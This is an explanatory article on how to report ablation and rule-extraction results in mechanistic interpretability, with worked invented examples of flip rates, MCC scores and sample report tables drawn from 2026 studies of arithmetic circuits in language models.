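Evidence for one claim about a component can look like evidence for another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ablating five heads damaged the model's answers to questions about adding and subtracting times. Probes could read task information from the heads, and restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. These results could easily be mistaken for evidence that the leading head specifies which operation the model should perform.

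Quirke tested this by copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but a control activation from a prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.34. The head evidently carried general context rather than the operation. Quirke ran the full version of this test on about eight of 15 model-task combinations and found no clean transfer in any. He therefore recommends that researchers name the exact evidence behind each claim about a component's role.

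### Why a strong effect can have a poor rule

The vocabulary may lack the right predicate, which Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of MechaRule. Suppose that ablating a channel breaks an addition exactly when the last digits of the operands add up to 10 or more. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. If each predicate in the vocabulary tests only one operand's last digit, the researcher might find the rule "either operand ends in 9, or the first ends in 8". This rule catches 24 of the 45 pairs and wrongly includes four others, so its MCC is 0.51 if all pairs are equally common. Adding the predicate "the last digits add up to at least 10" raises the MCC to 1.

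The trigger may also be distributed, meaning that many properties of the prompt each make a flip slightly more likely and none decides the outcome. In that case, each predicate added to the rule will raise the score only slightly.

Finally, there may be too few flips to find or test a rule, even if the flip rate is high. If a model answers only 50 prompts correctly and an ablation flips 20 of them, the flip rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 55%. The effect is clearly large, but holding out half the prompts leaves only about ten flips for fitting the rule and ten for testing it, which is too few for a reliable MCC.

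To narrow down the cause, the researcher can train a flexible classifier, such as a large ensemble of decision trees, to predict the flips from the text of the prompts. If it succeeds on held-out prompts where short rules fail, the text contains the necessary information, so it makes sense to look for new predicates or allow longer rules. If the classifier also fails and more prompts don't help, the flips may depend on something that is hard to infer from the text, such as how close the model's decision was.

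### Recent proposals

Several papers from 2026 propose stricter reporting in mechanistic interpretability, mostly for causal claims. Lin and Liu borrow a convention from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the assumptions under which their data support it. They want a paper to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only an association
- name the strategy that supports a causal claim
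- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- give a test of each core assumption, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it
- discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail

One assumption in the running example is that replacing the channel's activation with its average removes the channel's signal without adding a misleading one. Repeating the ablation with another replacement value would test this. If the flips changed a lot, the researcher would have to limit the claim to ablation with the average value.

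Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on such assumptions. They found that five of the papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support causal claims without stating the assumptions separately. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and could not have seen a section in the main text. The smaller audit searched the main texts, but it used one coder and a hand-picked sample.

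*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which two papers gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but used methods too different for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want researchers to publish their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form, so that an auditor can recompute the results. They also ask for negative cases and continuous public review after publication.

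An invented audit of a medical model shows why a report should state the outcome measure. Several components seemed important when the auditors looked only at the probability of the label "urgent". When they compared the logits of "urgent" and a non-urgent label, the same components had negligible or negative effects.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. This applies to any list of reporting items, since a researcher could report every item and still have chosen a vocabulary that misses the real trigger.

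The wording of a claim also has to match its evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. If a paper used several methods, the study compared each claim with the one that directly supported it. Likewise, a reader should check "the model needs this channel" against the ablation, and "the channel matters when the first operand ends in 5" against the rule's score on held-out data.

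### The localization report

A sample report for the running example needs one more invented number. Suppose the researcher originally gave the model 12,500 addition prompts and it answered 10,000 correctly.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | One MLP output channel; layer not recorded |
| Replacement value | The channel's average activation over addition prompts |
| Token positions | Not recorded |
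| Outcome measure | Whether the answer is exactly right |
| Eligible inputs | 10,000 correctly answered prompts out of 12,500 |
| Flips from correct to wrong | 500, or 5.0% (95% interval 4.6% to 5.4%) |
| Flips from wrong to correct | Not measured; 2,500 eligible inputs |
| Flip rate on held-out data | Not measured |
| Search recall | Not measured |
| Random components for comparison | Not measured |

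The token positions matter because a component may affect the output while the model processes the prompt or while it generates the answer. In Quirke's example, restoring the head's activation at the answer's tokens instead of the prompt's repaired only 6% of the damage. For the main arithmetic head in the same model, restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens repaired only 2%. In their main experiments, Sovrano and colleagues ablate channels only while the model generates its answer, so a channel that matters only while the model processes the prompt would appear to have no effect.

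A count of zero needs an interval too. In another experiment, Quirke tried to make the same model perform a different operation by adding a vector to its activations. The model gave the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials, but the 95% interval extends to a success rate of 10.9%. He also distinguishes a negative result from a failed test. When the setup for a second model failed before he could intervene, he didn't count the attempt as evidence either way. The specimen report similarly lists flips from wrong to correct as "not measured" rather than "0%".

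Search recall is the share of influential components that the search found. It should be reported with an effect size, because strong effects are easier to find. For example, Sovrano and colleagues compared their search with exhaustive ablation of the same shortlist. The search found 97% of the components with the strongest effects but only 66% of all those above the study's threshold.

Random components provide a baseline for the flip rate. A rate of 5% is unremarkable if random channels in the same layer flip 4% of answers, but it would stand out if they flip 0.1%. Researchers who follow Méloux and colleagues would also report how often the search finds the same channel on resampled data.

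### The rule report

The entries for the rule look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Flips from correct to wrong |
| Available predicates | Not recorded |
| Rule | First operand ends in 5 AND result is at least 90 |
| Length | One clause with two predicates |
| True positives, false positives | 420, 180 |
| False negatives, true negatives | 80, 9,320 |
| Prevalence | 5% |
| Rule coverage | 6% |
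| Precision, recall | 0.70, 0.84 |
| MCC on all data | 0.75 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.78) |
| MCC on held-out data | Not measured |
| Null control | Not measured |

The interval for the MCC is narrow, but it doesn't account for the search for a rule, since the researcher had access to all 10,000 prompts when proposing it. A score of 0.40 on held-out prompts would mean that much of the rule's fit was specific to the original prompts.

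A reader needs to know the available predicates and the maximum rule length to judge how large the search was. A list of predicates also helps explain failures, since a reader who sees that it has no test for carrying can suggest one. The entry should also state how the researcher decides whether each predicate is true. A short program can check whether an operand ends in 5, but in a jailbreak study a language model might have to judge whether a prompt "asks for a role-play", and its mistakes would count as mistakes of the rule. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the source of such labels as a separate choice from the measure that scores them.

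From the completed entries, the researcher could write the following summary:

*Replacing this channel's activation with its average over addition prompts makes the model wrong on 5% of the addition prompts it otherwise answers correctly. On the prompts used to find it, the rule "the first operand ends in 5 and the result is at least 90" identifies these flips with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.84.*

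Because of the missing entries, the researcher can't yet make the stronger claims that the rule predicts flips on new prompts, that the channel matters more than others in its layer, or that the search found most of the influential channels.

### From candidates to held-out rules

A report on a single channel doesn't show how many channels the researcher tried. Suppose the channel came from a larger study with these invented results:

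| Step | Channels left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| All output channels in the model | 100,000 | |
| Shortlisted with gradient estimates | 1,000 | 1% |
| Localized by exact ablation | 50 | 5% |
| With any extracted rule | 40 | 80% |
| With a held-out MCC of at least 0.70 | 10 | 25% |

The final ten channels are 25% of those with rules, 20% of the localized channels and 1% of the shortlist. The 20% measures how often a short rule can describe an influential component. The corresponding figure for MechaRule is 23%, or 399 of 1,749 localized components. When Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored rules on all the data, 1,210 components passed instead of 399, so it matters which count a paper puts first.

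Only exact ablation supports a causal claim. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, likewise recommends screening with methods that need little compute and using stronger causal methods for more definitive claims.

The table also doesn't cover the 99,000 channels that the shortlist left out. The researcher could ablate a random 1,000 of them. Even if none passed the threshold, the 95% interval would include rates up to 0.37%, or about 360 missed channels. The search might then have found only 12% of the influential channels in the model. Ruling this out would require a much larger sample.

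A paper should report union coverage separately for each step. Suppose the 50 localized channels together flip 90% of the eligible prompts, while the ten with good rules flip 30%. The channels with good rules then account for a third of the flips, and their rules may miss some of those. A summary that mentions 90% coverage and rules with an MCC above 0.70 in the same sentence would wrongly suggest that the rules account for nearly all the flips.

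### Eligible inputs and all inputs

The channel flips 500 answers, which is 5% of the 10,000 eligible prompts but 4% of all 12,500. In general,

share of all inputs = share of eligible inputs × share of inputs that are eligible

The difference is small here because the model answers most prompts correctly. For GPT-J, an older open model, Sovrano and colleagues found components whose ablations together flip 100% of the correct arithmetic answers. But GPT-J answers only about 2% of the prompts correctly, so these flips occur on about 2% of all prompts.

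The share of eligible inputs is better for studying how the model produces correct answers, because it excludes prompts the model already gets wrong, which can't flip from correct to wrong. The share of all inputs is better for judging an ablation's practical effect, and it lets you combine flips in both directions. Suppose an ablation makes 500 of 10,000 correct answers wrong and corrects 50 of 2,500 wrong answers. The eligible rates are 5% and 2%, which can't be subtracted because they have different denominators. As shares of all 12,500 inputs, the flips are 4% and 0.4%, so accuracy falls by 3.6 percentage points, from 80% to 76.4%.

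The choice also affects the rule's score. If the rule returns yes on 150 of the 2,500 prompts that the model gets wrong, all 150 are false positives for flips from correct to wrong. Precision then falls from 0.70 to 0.56 and the MCC from 0.75 to 0.67, so the same rule passes a cutoff of 0.70 on eligible inputs but fails it on all inputs. The score on all inputs is relevant to someone who has to use the rule without knowing whether the model's answer is correct. Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things, so the report has to state which inputs it uses.

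### Open choices

Multiplying the flip rate by the MCC would give a single score that makes components easier to rank, but it would hide whether a low score comes from a low flip rate or a low MCC. A channel that flips half of all answers and has a rule with an MCC of 0.10 would get the same score, 0.05, as a channel that flips 5% of answers and has a perfect rule, even though only the first needs a better explanation.

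Another option is to report the share of eligible inputs that flip and that the rule identifies. In the running example, this is 420 out of 10,000, or 4.2%. This measure is easy to interpret, but a rule that always returned yes would score higher, at 5%. The share can be useful alongside the two separate results but can't replace them.

A fixed MCC cutoff gives a simple count and helps researchers decide which components to investigate further. If they choose it in advance, they can't adjust it to make the results look better. But two studies could each find ten of 50 channels above 0.70 even if the other 40 score near 0.65 in one study and near zero in the other. Sovrano and colleagues partly address this by giving counts at several cutoffs, from 399 rules at 0.70 to 12 at 0.90. Publishing scores for every component, including those with no rule, takes little extra work and lets readers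 apply their own cutoff. It is then best to use the cutoff only to select components and to describe the results with the full distribution.

Precision and recall belong next to the MCC, which doesn't separate missed flips from false positives. If a paper gives only the MCC, the prevalence p and the rule coverage k, a reader can still recover the share of true positives by rearranging the formula for the MCC:

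TP/N = kp + MCC × √(k(1 − k) × p(1 − p))

In the running example, this is 0.003 + 0.75 × 0.0518 ≈ 0.042, or about 420 of the 10,000 prompts. Dividing by the coverage of 0.06 gives a precision of 0.70, and dividing by the prevalence of 0.05 gives a recall of 0.84. Readers can't do this calculation without the coverage and prevalence. The four counts take one line in a table and make the calculation unnecessary, so there is little reason to leave them out.
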